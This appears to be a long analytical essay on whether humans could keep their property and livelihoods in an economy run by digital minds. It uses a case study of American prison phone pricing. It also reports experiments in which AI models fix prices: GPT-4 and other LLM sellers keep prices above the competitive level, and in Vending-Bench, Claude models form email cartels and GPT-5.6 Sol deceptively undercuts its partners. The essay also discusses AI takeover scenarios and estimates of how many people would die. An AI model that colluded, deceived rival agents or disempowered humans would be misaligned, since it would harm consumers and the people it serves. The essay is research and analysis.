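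The commenter with the Costa Rica example thinks that humans will start as owners and probably stay owners. AIs will arrive in a world that already has laws and property, and humans, unlike animals, can talk to AIs and sign contracts with them. Workers already sell their labour to billionaires for far more than $77, and countries with tiny armies trade with powerful neighbours who could invade them, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. So AIs might get rich within the existing system without needing to overthrow it. The commenter expects AIs to eventually enforce laws descended from today's.

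A critic answered that property rights have always depended on the balance of power, and that even radio upset that balance in many democracies. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi also sees no reason to expect human property rights to stay meaningful in an economy that AI systems dominate.

The commenter replied that there may be no natural line between humans and AI systems, since some AI systems will be no smarter than people. Political conflict might instead be between workers and property owners. This offers humans only limited reassurance, because most of the workers would be digital.

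A price rise is harder to classify as giving or taking, because a meal belongs to the seller until someone buys it. A seller who raises the price from $6 to $11 is only refusing to part with the meal for less, just as Arnault refuses to part with his $77. But the buyer ends up $5 poorer, much as if someone had taken the money.

So what humans own matters, as well as how much. Arnault's position is secure because he already has what others are asking for. Humans who own the fields and power stations can likewise refuse any offer they don't like, whereas humans with money in the bank depend on other people's willingness to sell.

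### Would slight concern be enough?

Humans may not need to own anything if digital minds care about them a little. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post by Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, notes that plenty of horses still exist because some people like having them. Soares thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans in that way.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is more hopeful. It considers a world in which AI systems have seized effectively all power, and estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month. They would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even an extremely weak preference for human survival could be enough for them to accept the delay.

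It puts the chance that AI systems would have such a preference, or some outside reason to act as if they did, at perhaps 85%. It gives a 20% chance that the preference would be too weak to help, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and is strong enough. Other dangers remain, such as deaths during the takeover itself, and its overall guess is that about half of all people would die after a takeover. A reader who accepted the reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Such concern is also treated as unlikely in *Resources for Chapter 5*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These are all guesses about the motives of AI systems that don't yet exist.

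*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives some reason for optimism that AI systems would let humans survive. Most humans would want to save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took few resources. AI systems learn from human writing, so they might pick up a similar attitude towards humans, who would then live comfortably on a tiny share of resources but have no power. One reader called this a fragile equilibrium, because humans would die out if AI systems valued them slightly less, and AI systems would share power with humans if they valued them slightly more.

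Humans would also have to compete with other good causes. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a distant successor of today's models, GPT-100, refusing to set aside an Earth for humans because GPT-99 would want one too, and so would GPT-98. Another reader thought humans had a better claim, as the species that made AI possible.

How much digital minds would have to care about humans to forgo the squeeze depends on the size of the economy. In the worked example, forgoing the 10% squeeze costs them $1.5 trillion a year, or 1.25 parts in a million of their income after 10,000-fold growth. If they were willing to give up only a billionth of their income, that would come to $1.2 billion a year, about 15 cents per human. The economy would have to be 12.5 million times its present size for a billionth of it to cover the $1.5 trillion, and 125 million times for it to cover the full $15 trillion bill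 for necessities.

Redwood Research reaches a more reassuring answer because it compares the cost with everything that AI systems might ever own. Patient AI systems might well make that comparison. But Redwood Research lists impatience among the reasons slight concern could fail, and a seller that has to pay this year's rent may not be able to be patient.

Scarcity could also raise the cost of keeping humans alive. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI that would pay $1 to keep a person alive in an economy that is taking the Earth apart for materials. Food and oxygen would be expensive manufactured goods, and $1 wouldn't buy much of either. If the cost of keeping humans alive rose as fast as total wealth, growth would never make an AI's slight concern for humans enough to keep them alive.

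The cost of sparing humans would also fall unevenly. It is tiny for the digital economy as a whole, but the firms that sell food to humans might depend on those sales for all their profit. A firm that spared humans would earn less than one that didn't, and might grow more slowly. Redwood Research describes a similar problem, in which AI systems race to expand and none can spare humans on its own without falling behind.

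Even if no seller was kind to humans, one rich digital mind with a mild fondness for them could pay part of their food bills or open a shop that sells at cost. But it might prefer a cheaper way to keep them alive. Redwood Research notes that AI systems with weak concern for humans might house people in shelters while boiling the oceans, or scan their brains and run them as uploads, which might cost a thousand times less than preserving the Earth. Uploads wouldn't need food, but they would have to pay for electricity and hardware in the same markets as every other digital mind.

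## Telephone calls from American jails: a poor, captive group that sellers did charge heavily

If the share argument were right, sellers would not charge very poor groups heavily. American prisoners and their families are a useful test because they own little and have had to buy telephone calls from private firms.

Martha Wright-Reed was blind and could not write letters or travel far, so she kept in touch with her grandson in prison by phone, often spending hundreds of dollars a month. In 2003 she and others petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, to bring prices down. The best data on the business come from the proceedings that followed, especially the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2024), an order based on the firms' accounts for 2022.

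### A small market made of smaller contracts

Twelve firms carried about 99% of the call minutes on record, and two of them were much larger than the rest. Prison Phone Justice's *FCC slashes prison and jail phone rates*, an article on a campaign site, lists ViaPath and Securus among the specialists in the trade. The twelve firms took in $1.34 billion in 2022 from calls, video calls and related fees, or about 0.005% of that year's US GDP of about $26 trillion. That is half the 0.01% of resources that Shulman and Bostrom imagined for humanity.

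The customers were poor even before they went to prison. The FCC cites an estimate that their median income had been $19,185 a year, compared with $28,760 for the country as a whole, both in 2014. One former prisoner told the FCC that prison work paid about 15 cents an hour. At that wage, a prisoner had to work six hours to pay for a 15-minute call, which cost an average of 90 cents in prisons.

The $1.34 billion was spread over some 2,750 contracts, worth a little under $500,000 a year each on average, so no firm could win it all at once. Firms wanted even the jails with fewer than 100 inmates, which brought in only about $35,000 a year each from domestic calls. A specialist that owns the software and the billing system has already paid much of C in the test s × W × f > C, so another jail probably adds little to its costs.

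Specialists also collected much smaller sums. In 2022 the firms took in $189 million from fees for services such as taking a card payment, against reported costs of $135 million. Global Tel*Link, now called ViaPath, used to keep the money in prepaid accounts that customers had left idle. It made an average of $1.2 million a month this way between April 2011 and August 2019, or about $120 million in all, according to a letter the FCC quotes from the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group. When the FCC ordered firms to refund idle accounts automatically, it exempted balances of $1.50 or less.

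### The jail chooses and the caller pays

A prison or jail usually invites bids and awards one firm the exclusive right to carry its calls. The contract typically runs for several years and then renews automatically. Inmates and their families have no say in the choice and can't switch firms if the price rises. Many contracts also required the firm to pay the jail a "site commission", usually out of what callers paid. Commissions came to $433 million in 2022, about a third of the industry's revenue.

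Pay Tel, one of the smaller firms, told the FCC that a firm does best by making the jail an attractive offer, and a jail does best by choosing the firm that pays it most. Neither has an incentive to consider the people who pay for the calls.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a minute costs any firm 8 cents to supply. Firm A offers to charge callers 10 cents and pay the jail nothing. Firm B offers to charge 20 cents and pay the jail a commission of 10. Each would keep 2 cents a minute, but a jail that wants money picks B. If more firms bid, they may offer larger commissions and reduce that 2-cent profit towards zero, but callers will still pay 20 cents.

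Firms told the FCC that this bidding made the market competitive. The FCC replied that this kind of competition doesn't lower prices for callers, and it has called the market "a prime example of market failure". The competition argument depends on the person who pays also choosing the seller. Here the jail chose the seller, so the jail benefited when rival firms competed hard.

A county that takes a commission of 10 cents a minute on inmates' calls raises public money from their families much as a tax would, but nobody has to vote for a tax and a private company sends the bill. Governments and sellers can therefore sometimes tax a weak group and overcharge it through the same price.

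Callers also found it hard to cut back. FCC staff estimated that a 10% rise in price reduces calling by at least 3%. If the reduction is only 3%, revenue rises by almost 7%. An unconstrained monopolist would keep raising its price until further rises reduced calling much more than that, so either the estimate is too low or something was already holding prices down. State and federal rules were probably part of the reason. Former inmates told the FCC that they had gone without soap or decent food to pay for calls, and a California state senator cited research that more than one in three families go into debt over calls and visits.

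### Prices and costs

The cost of providing a call depends on which expenses are counted. Carrying one more minute costs less than a cent. The average cost per minute is 2.9 cents when all the firms' audio costs are included, and 7.5 cents when security work such as recording and monitoring is added. A 15-minute call therefore costs less than 15 cents, about 44 cents or about $1.13 on these three measures. Nearly the whole price was markup over the cost of carrying the extra minutes, though some of that markup paid for equipment and staff that a firm needs.

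The table compares average prices in 2022 with the costs the firms reported, including security. The prices are for in-state calls, which had no federal cap at the time, although some states had their own rules.

| Facility | Average price, 15 minutes | Reported cost, 15 minutes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $0.90 | $1.10 |
| Large jails (1,000 or more inmates) | $1.49 | $0.90 |
| Medium jails (350–999) | $2.31 | $1.20 |
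| Small jails (100–349) | $2.73 | $1.30 |
| Very small jails (under 100) | $2.70 | $1.80 |

Callers in small and medium jails paid about twice the reported cost of providing the calls, while callers in prisons paid slightly less than that cost.

The firms also reported expenses, including commissions, that exceeded their revenue by $219 million, or 16%. The FCC found such losses hard to believe because experienced companies had bid for these contracts voluntarily, and it concluded that the reported costs were probably too high. About half of the firms' net investment in audio calls was goodwill, the premium that a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. If a buyer pays extra for a firm because its contracts are lucrative and then counts that payment as a cost, the reported costs partly reflect the high prices charged for calls.

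Some of the losses may have been real. A firm that promises a jail too large a commission can lose money even on overpriced calls, and the press reported in 2024 that Securus might file for bankruptcy. Overcharging a poor group doesn't guarantee a profit when several firms are bidding for the right to do it, but that bidding did little to help the callers.

### Price caps since 2013

The FCC first capped prices in 2013, but only for calls between states, after finding that they greatly exceeded reasonable costs. The limit was 21 cents a minute for prepaid calls and 25 cents for collect calls, or $3.15 and $3.75 for 15 minutes. When the FCC tried to cap calls within states as well, firms sued, and in 2017 a federal court ruled that it lacked the authority to do so. In 2021 the FCC lowered the interstate caps for prisons and large jails.

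The Martha Wright-Reed Act, which became law in January 2023, gave the FCC the power it had lacked and also covers video calls. In July 2024 the FCC used the Act to cap the price of all domestic audio calls at 6 to 12 cents a minute and to ban site commissions and separate fees. It estimated that callers would gain about $386 million a year, of which $362 million would come from the firms and the jails. That $362 million equals 27% of the industry's 2022 revenue, a rough measure of the squeeze.

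Massachusetts went further and made calls free starting in December 2023, with the state paying for them. The legislature had first chosen an earlier date, but the governor asked for a later one, partly because the budget for free calls was $20 million short.

Phone companies, sheriffs and state attorneys general soon complained about the federal caps, according to Bertram (2025) in *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*, published by the Prison Policy Initiative. In mid-2025 the FCC postponed the deadlines to April 2027, and that October it adopted higher caps instead. The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) sets these caps by dividing costs only by the minutes that callers pay for, which leaves out free calls and so raises the cost per minute. It also counts all the security costs that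 firms reported, and allows up to 2 cents a minute for the jail's own expenses. Bertram adds that the FCC included a 6.7% allowance for inflation at the last moment.

The next table shows the price of a 15-minute call at the per-minute caps listed by Bertram and in the Prison Policy Initiative's *FCC postpones its groundbreaking 2024 rules*.

| Facility | Before the 2024 order (interstate only) | 2024 order | Since April 2026 |
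|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $2.10 | $0.90 | $1.65 |
| Large jails | $2.40 | $0.90 | $1.50 |
| Medium jails | $3.15 | $1.05 | $1.80 |
| Small jails | $3.15 | $1.35 | $1.95 |
| Jails with 50–99 inmates | $3.15 | $1.80 | $2.25 |
| Jails with under 50 inmates | $3.15 | $1.80 | $2.85 |

Firms have had to comply with the caps in the last column since 6 April 2026, and the caps still applied in late 2026. They matter in small jails, where the $1.95 limit is 29% below the average price in 2022. The prison cap of $1.65 is far above the 90 cents that prisoners were paying on average, so it affects only the most expensive prisons.

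Both sides are still trying to change the rules. UCC Media Justice, a church group that is challenging the higher 2025 caps, reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld most of the 2024 order, including the FCC's power to ban commissions. The same court expects to hear arguments about the 2025 caps in 2027. According to Law360's *Ga. Sheriff Says Call Rate Cap Waiver Needed For Rural Jails*, one of the largest firms has asked to charge more than the cap, and a Georgia sheriff supports the request.

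The ban on commissions remains, but it may not last. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Urges Court to Pause Prison Phone Case as Agency Changes Rules* describes a hearing at which the FCC's lawyer said the agency would keep the ban in place but not defend it, which the judge called unusual. FCC Commissioner Gomez has claimed that a footnote in the 2025 order may let jails collect more than the 2 cents.

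Firms and sheriffs had warned that low caps would make small jails unprofitable to serve. If they were right, a cap meant to stop high markups would have left inmates in those jails unable to call at any price. In the one known case, the jail in Baxter County, Arkansas, which had been receiving a commission from Securus, cancelled all calls in March 2025, according to Prison Phone Justice's *FCC releases final version order gutting 2024 phone cap regulations*. Bertram says that thousands of other facilities adopted the lower rates without trouble. But they had those rates for only a few months, which is too short to show whether firms would have stopped serving the smallest jails when their contracts ended.

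### Could digital sellers do the same?

The share argument fails in this market. The firms had reason to compare their revenue only with their own costs, not with US GDP, and a contract worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year was enough to attract them. A firm staffed by cheap digital workers might find even smaller contracts worthwhile.

But the high prices depended on the exclusive contract. Most people can buy food at another shop, and if rival AI sellers compete for them, a firm that charged double would lose its customers. Humans would be in the inmates' position if somebody else chose their supplier. The owner of a large housing estate might sell one firm the right to supply its electricity, or a government might hire a single company to feed everybody on a basic income. If the owner or the government then took a commission, more firms bidding for the contract wouldn't necessarily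 lower prices. People also need food more than they need telephone calls, so they would probably cut back even less when the price rose.

Most American states don't let people vote while they are in prison for a serious crime, so the inmates needed political help from outside. They got it from relatives, churches and politicians of both parties. The consumer group NCLC (2026) notes that the Senate passed the Act unanimously and the FCC adopted the 2024 caps unanimously. Many voters have a relative who has been in prison, or can imagine having one. Digital voters would have no human relatives, except for emulations who still felt close to the families of the people they were copied from.

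Political help was also slow. Wright-Reed petitioned 19 years before the Act that bears her name, and the FCC replaced the 2024 caps after only 15 months. Hanson's emulation era might be over in a year or two, so help that slow could come too late.

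## AI sellers in pricing experiments: does competition keep prices near cost?

Callers in American jails overpaid because the jail chose the phone company and gave it an exclusive contract. But most people choose where they buy their food. According to the competition argument, if they still have that choice when digital minds run the shops, no seller will be able to charge much more than cost.

Suppose a city eats a million meals a day. Each meal costs $5 to supply, and a hundred sellers with equal shares all charge $11, so each seller earns $60,000 a day above cost. A seller that drops its price to $10.90 and wins the whole city earns $5.9 million a day. Its rivals have to charge even less to get their customers back, and the price cuts stop only when the price is close to $5.

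A single seller can start this. It doesn't need to care about humans, but it must accept a normal return, meaning what its money would earn elsewhere, and be able to expand. If it can cook only 10,000 meals a day, everyone it can't serve still pays $11, and it has no reason to charge much less than that. Cheap copying of digital workers would supply trained cooks and managers, but not kitchens, vans or farmland.

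Hanson used the same reasoning to predict that copying would drive down the wages of emulated lawyers. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, he adds that enough lawyers must be willing to be copied that they can't effectively conspire to keep wages high. Food sellers might conspire too. Even perfect competition lowers prices only to cost, which may rise if machines need the same land and energy.

### How many sellers could keep a price high

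In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without meeting or signing anything, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price.

Suppose n sellers have the same costs and sell identical meals. At the high price they earn a total profit of Π in each period and share it equally. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on profit one period from now, so that with δ at 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. A seller that cooperates for ever earns

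(Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / [n(1 − δ)]

If it undercuts the others by a cent, it takes almost the whole Π once. The others respond by selling at cost from then on, and it earns nothing more. Cooperating is at least as good when Π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, four need 0.75 and a hundred need 0.99.

In an economy that doubles every month, a dollar invested today becomes two in a month, so a dollar of profit a month away is worth 50 cents now. If sellers can change prices every hour, or about 730 times a month, δ is (1/2)^(1/730), or about 0.99905, and the condition holds for up to about 1,050 sellers. The limit depends heavily on how soon rivals respond to a price cut.

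| Time before rivals respond | δ | Most sellers who could keep the price high |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.5 | 2 |
| One day | 0.977 | 44 |
| One hour | 0.99905 | about 1,050 |
| One minute | 0.999984 | about 63,000 |

These figures assume that the profit from selling to humans stays the same. If human spending doubled every two months, future profits would matter more and the hourly limit would be about 2,100.

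Fast growth on its own makes collusion harder, because it makes sellers less willing to wait for future profits. At today's growth rate, with a 5% annual return on money, hourly repricing would in theory let about 180,000 sellers keep a price high. Nobody sees tacit cartels that large. The calculation shows only that a high price could last if every seller expected all the others to defend it. Prices can also stay at cost, because sellers who all expect one another to sell at cost can't gain by charging more.

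### Entry, secret discounts and cheaper rivals

The formula also assumes a fixed number of equal sellers who see every price. Each of those assumptions could easily fail.

**Entry.** At $11 a meal, the city's sellers together earn $6 million a day above cost. If a kitchen costs $3,000 a day to keep open, newcomers can make money until there are 2,000 kitchens, well beyond the limit of 1,050. Cooperation would probably fail sooner, because a seller whose share barely covers the cost of its kitchen has little to lose from retaliation.

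Fast repricing can also keep newcomers out. If the existing sellers can cut their price to $5 within an hour of a rival opening, nobody will want to build a kitchen that has no other use. A firm that rents a kitchen by the day and staffs it with copies takes a much smaller risk.

**Secret discounts.** Suppose one of a thousand sellers doubles its sales by quietly offering some customers a slightly lower price. Each rival loses about 0.1% of its business, which is hard to tell from an ordinary slow day. With monthly doubling, the next month's profits are worth as much as all later profits. A seller that can double its profit for more than a month before anyone notices therefore comes out ahead, even if it earns nothing afterwards. Software that checks every posted price might miss this, since a digital seller could send each buyer a private offer.

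**Unequal costs.** Suppose one seller can supply a meal for $4 while every other seller's cost is $5. Under the cartel, it earns $7 a meal, but only on its own share of sales. If it leaves and the others retaliate by charging $5, it can charge $4.99 and earn 99 cents on every meal in the city. When more than seven sellers split sales equally, it earns more by leaving, provided it can cook enough. The price then settles just below the other sellers' cost of $5.

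The other sellers could offer the cheap one a larger share to stay. That takes some negotiation, which would be harder among a thousand sellers than among three.

### Two sellers who cannot talk

Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early experiment on whether software colludes. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each price tends to bring in each situation. Two such programs, selling slightly different products, came to charge more than the competitive price. The programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return gradually to the high price. Other economists questioned whether this was deliberate coordination, because programs that stop exploring too early can also get stuck at high prices. The programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them.

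Language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The researchers told each copy to maximize its long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The copies couldn't communicate, and the researchers didn't tell them that their rival was a computer.

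If the product costs 1 to make, the competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. In the first experiments, from December 2023 to January 2024, prices ended above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers tried. The average price was 1.69 under the set that mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The other set only repeated the goal of profit, and prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level.

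The researchers also tested whether fear of a price war helped keep prices high. They reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. Both effects are small compared with the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of the high prices.

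Telling the models that earlier profits were better than later ones made almost no difference to prices. In theory, impatience undermines collusion, but two sellers of identical goods can sustain it with a δ as low as 0.5, so a mild preference for early profit might not have changed the behaviour of perfectly rational sellers either.

Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Its average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level, and the two firms together earned 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought.

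Even that level is well above cost, because the simulated buyers have preferences between products. In this kind of market the competitive markup is

m = μ / (1 − s)

where μ measures how strongly buyers prefer particular products and s is one seller's share of all potential buyers. The experiments set μ at 0.25. With two sellers s is about 0.47, so m is 0.47. With a million sellers s would be almost zero, but m would still be 0.25, a quarter of the cost. Competition removes the whole markup only when buyers don't care whose product they get. That is more plausible for a sack of rice than for a flat near one's family.

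### Four sellers using different models

Real shops would probably not all use the same software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and four cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each mix of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price with four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In the table, 0% means competitive profit and 100% means monopoly profit.

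| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit | Runs near the competitive outcome (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 0 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 10 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 0 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 10 |

The market with one of each model came closest to the outcome expected under the competition argument, but it was not reliably competitive: three of its 20 runs ended near monopoly profit. Variety alone doesn't explain the result, because across all the markets, Lee found no significant difference in collusion between those with mixed models and those with four copies of one.

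The GPT markets had the highest prices and the lowest profits. GPT's notes contained a rule to stay close to rivals' prices but no profit calculations, so prices in the whole group rose above the monopoly level and the sellers lost customers. Four of the Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller had happened to open with, and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. Bad pricing software can therefore make people overpay even when no seller gains from it.

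In Lee's market, a seller that undercuts a monopoly-level price by charging 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one round. If the others then return to competitive prices, it earns 0.08 a round, which is 0.12 less than before the cut. Two rounds of retaliation are therefore enough to outweigh the one-time gain of 0.14.

Yet the models often didn't retaliate. After round 30, Claude and Gemini lowered their prices in the round after a new undercut only about one time in five. Their high prices seem to have lasted mostly because nobody challenged them. The experiment allowed no new sellers, who could have taken many of their customers by charging slightly less.

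When Lee mixed two models, the one that raised prices earned less than the one that followed with slightly lower prices. DeepSeek earned the most, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. When Fish and colleagues paired sellers given different sets of instructions, the seller with the hint about undercutting also earned more. If firms grow by reinvesting their profits, undercutters should gradually replace the sellers that hold prices up. This supports the argument that competition keeps prices near cost in the long run, though buyers gain little if sellers only slightly undercut a monopoly price.

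Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms run by language models could each sell two products and had different costs. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Unequal costs can break up a price-fixing cartel, but they can also help sellers divide the market. Humans might then have to buy all their bread from one digital firm and all their electricity from another.

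Some evidence also comes from real markets, in a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which Lee cites. In local markets with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Vending machines that can send email

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another.

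Several models have used the email to fix prices. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6's successor still joined cartels, but less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a price-fixing scheme in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

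Such a deal can break down quickly, as it did in a July game between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same game, adds that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed and not committed fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. Management answered every report by saying it might or might not act, and it never did.

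Sol's defection lowered the price by one cent, leaving it 64 cents, or 43%, above the bottle's $1.50 cost. If the models had kept undercutting one another by a cent a day, the price would have taken about two months to fall to cost. Some of Lee's DeepSeek markets did get close to the competitive price through a long series of one-cent cuts.

The Arena also gives models an unusual reason to break cartel agreements. The aim is to make more money than the other models, and a cartel that raises everyone's profits equally doesn't help any of them win. An ordinary firm benefits from extra profit even if its rivals earn the same, so real sellers might keep such agreements more faithfully than Sol did.

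By September the newest models had stopped forming cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in four games between those three models. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered the idea about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so a model could do well without a cartel.

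That is encouraging, because it suggests that a willingness to fix prices isn't inherent to capable AI. But the evidence comes from only four games, and a seller that refuses to join a cartel can still charge high prices. The GPT models in the two-seller experiments kept prices up without exchanging any messages.

Instructions may not be enough to prevent collusion. In a follow-up to Lin's experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026; also described by Lee) found that forbidding collusion in the models' instructions did not reduce it, while an outside enforcement system did. If instructions aren't enough, humans would depend on whoever runs the enforcement. In a digital majority, that might be a government elected mostly by digital minds.

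### A million copies and one decision

In the collusion condition, n is the number of independent decision-makers, which may be far smaller than the number of shops. If one decision-maker sets prices for a million shops, n is 1 and the condition holds for any δ, however impatient the decision-maker is.

Hanson suggested that something similar could happen with labour. To keep wages well above the cost of making one more copy, some families of copies might formally centralise the decision about how many to make, while informal arrangements might be enough for others. Individual copies would then no longer be free to copy themselves and push the wage down.

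Such a family could raise food prices without owning any kitchens. Suppose every kitchen in the city employs copies of the same cook, and the family raises its wages by $5 a meal, which increases the cost of a meal from $5 to $10. Even if the kitchens compete so fiercely that they earn no markup, households still pay the extra $5, because the markup is now part of the cook's wage.

Other families of cooks could offer to work for less. In his later book, Hanson expects competition between emulations of about 1,000 different people to hold wages near the cost of hardware. But 1,000 is just under the limit of 1,050 for hourly repricing, so in theory a thousand families that watched each other's wages closely could still keep them high. Like the kitchens, they would have trouble with newcomers, secret discounts and unequal costs.

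Copies of the same model don't always cooperate as sellers. Lee's markets with four copies ranged from strong collusion to none. Hanson had in mind copies that agree to obey a common decision, but Lee's copies could not talk to each other or make such an agreement.

Firms might also accidentally let one decision-maker set all their prices by buying the same pricing service. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots already offered several that help users set prices. Two rival shops could pick the same one and give their models identical instructions without knowing it. The company that ran the service could then change both shops' behaviour with one update.

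### Billions of minds, but perhaps four kitchens

These experiments had two to four sellers, while a digital economy might have billions of minds. Theory since the 1960s and laboratory tests with people both suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, so we can't conclude from four vending machines or four chatbots that a million food sellers would collude.

But an economy with many minds can still have few sellers in a particular market. The meal plant described earlier costs $1 million a year to keep open, so it needs 1,000 households that each buy 1,000 meals a year at a markup of $1. A town of 4,000 such households can support four plants, however many digital minds live elsewhere. Small human communities in a mostly digital population might therefore have only a few food suppliers, similar to the small number of sellers in Lee's experiment.

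Four sellers need a δ of at least 0.75. Even in an economy that doubles every month, they meet that condition if they respond to a price cut within about twelve days. If the four plants charged $11 for a meal that costs $5, they would collect $24 million a year above cost. Keeping the plants open would take $4 million of that, and the town would be overpaying by the other $20 million.

An overcharge of that size should attract a new seller. The town's households could sign contracts with a new supplier before it built anything, so that the old plants couldn't ruin it by suddenly cutting their prices. Or they could form a cooperative, open their own plant and hire digital staff at the going wage. Their plant would only have to cover its costs, so it would be the kind of seller that the competition argument requires. None of the experiments gave buyers either option, so the results probably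 overstate how easy collusion would be in an open market.

The experiments also leave out some of the buyers' weaknesses. Their simulated customers see every price, and many switch when a rival is cheaper. People in a digital economy might leave their shopping to AI agents, which have biases too. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on how online platforms and sellers can each learn to exploit such biases in ways that harm the shopper, without agreeing to do so. A cooperative could offer meals at $6 and still lose customers if their shopping agents kept choosing other sellers' meals at $11.

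The cooperative would also need money to build its plant. A town whose residents own land or have savings could pay for one, but a town living on a small basic income might not be able to borrow the money. Even with customers as its owners, the cooperative would have to pay the market price for farmland and electricity.

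## Small losses that compound: Caplan's arithmetic and lawful dispossession

Digital minds would have many occasions to take human property, but the share argument's conclusion that they wouldn't bother is based on only one. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson hoped that emulations would leave humans alone much as workers today leave pensioners alone. Bryan Caplan made this objection in his 2016 Econlib review of the book, where he pointed out that emulations think so fast that millennia pass for them in one human year. Even if each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, he wrote, the chance per human year is around 40%.

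If h is the chance in each generation and n is the number of generations, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − h)^n

Caplan doesn't give n, but his answer implies about 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39.4%.

The result depends on how long a generation lasts. At Hanson's 1,000 times human speed, one calendar year holds 100 generations of ten years, 40 of 25 years, or 5 of 200 years. The 200-year figure is closer to the working life Hanson expects. If h is 0.5%, the risk per calendar year would be 39%, 18% or 2.5%. Caplan could fairly answer that a 200-year generation has more time to turn on humans, so its h should be higher.

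Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than it offered. "A reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", he wrote, and he could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the era lasts. Caplan answered at Econlib that guarantees weren't the point. By his reckoning, emulations would probably wipe out biological humans about a year into the era, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with the argument. (At 40% a year, the risk actually passes one half during the second year.)

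Hanson's reply doesn't refute the calculation. Caplan doesn't expect any of this to happen, because he thinks people would choose docile workers to copy. He objects that Hanson can't assume emulations are psychologically like us and also expect them to leave humans alone for what would feel to them like thousands of years.

### What the 40% assumes

The formula applies the same h to every generation, no matter how many earlier generations have held back. That would be right if we knew h and it never changed.

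Suppose instead that h is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.005%. Over 100 generations the risk is 39.4% in the first case and 0.5% in the second, so the overall risk is about 20%. Survival is also evidence about h, because 100 peaceful generations are more likely if h is 0.005%. People who are still safe should therefore lean towards the lower figure.

| Generations | Risk if h is 0.5% | Risk if h could be either | Chance that h is 0.5%, given survival |
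|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 100 | 39% | 20% | 38% |
| 500 | 92% | 47% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 52% | 0.7% |

If h is certainly 0.5%, humans are almost sure to lose everything within 1,000 generations. If h could be either value, they have nearly an even chance of keeping their property, and most of the danger comes early. But for someone deciding beforehand whether to let such an era begin, the risk over the first 100 generations is still 20%.

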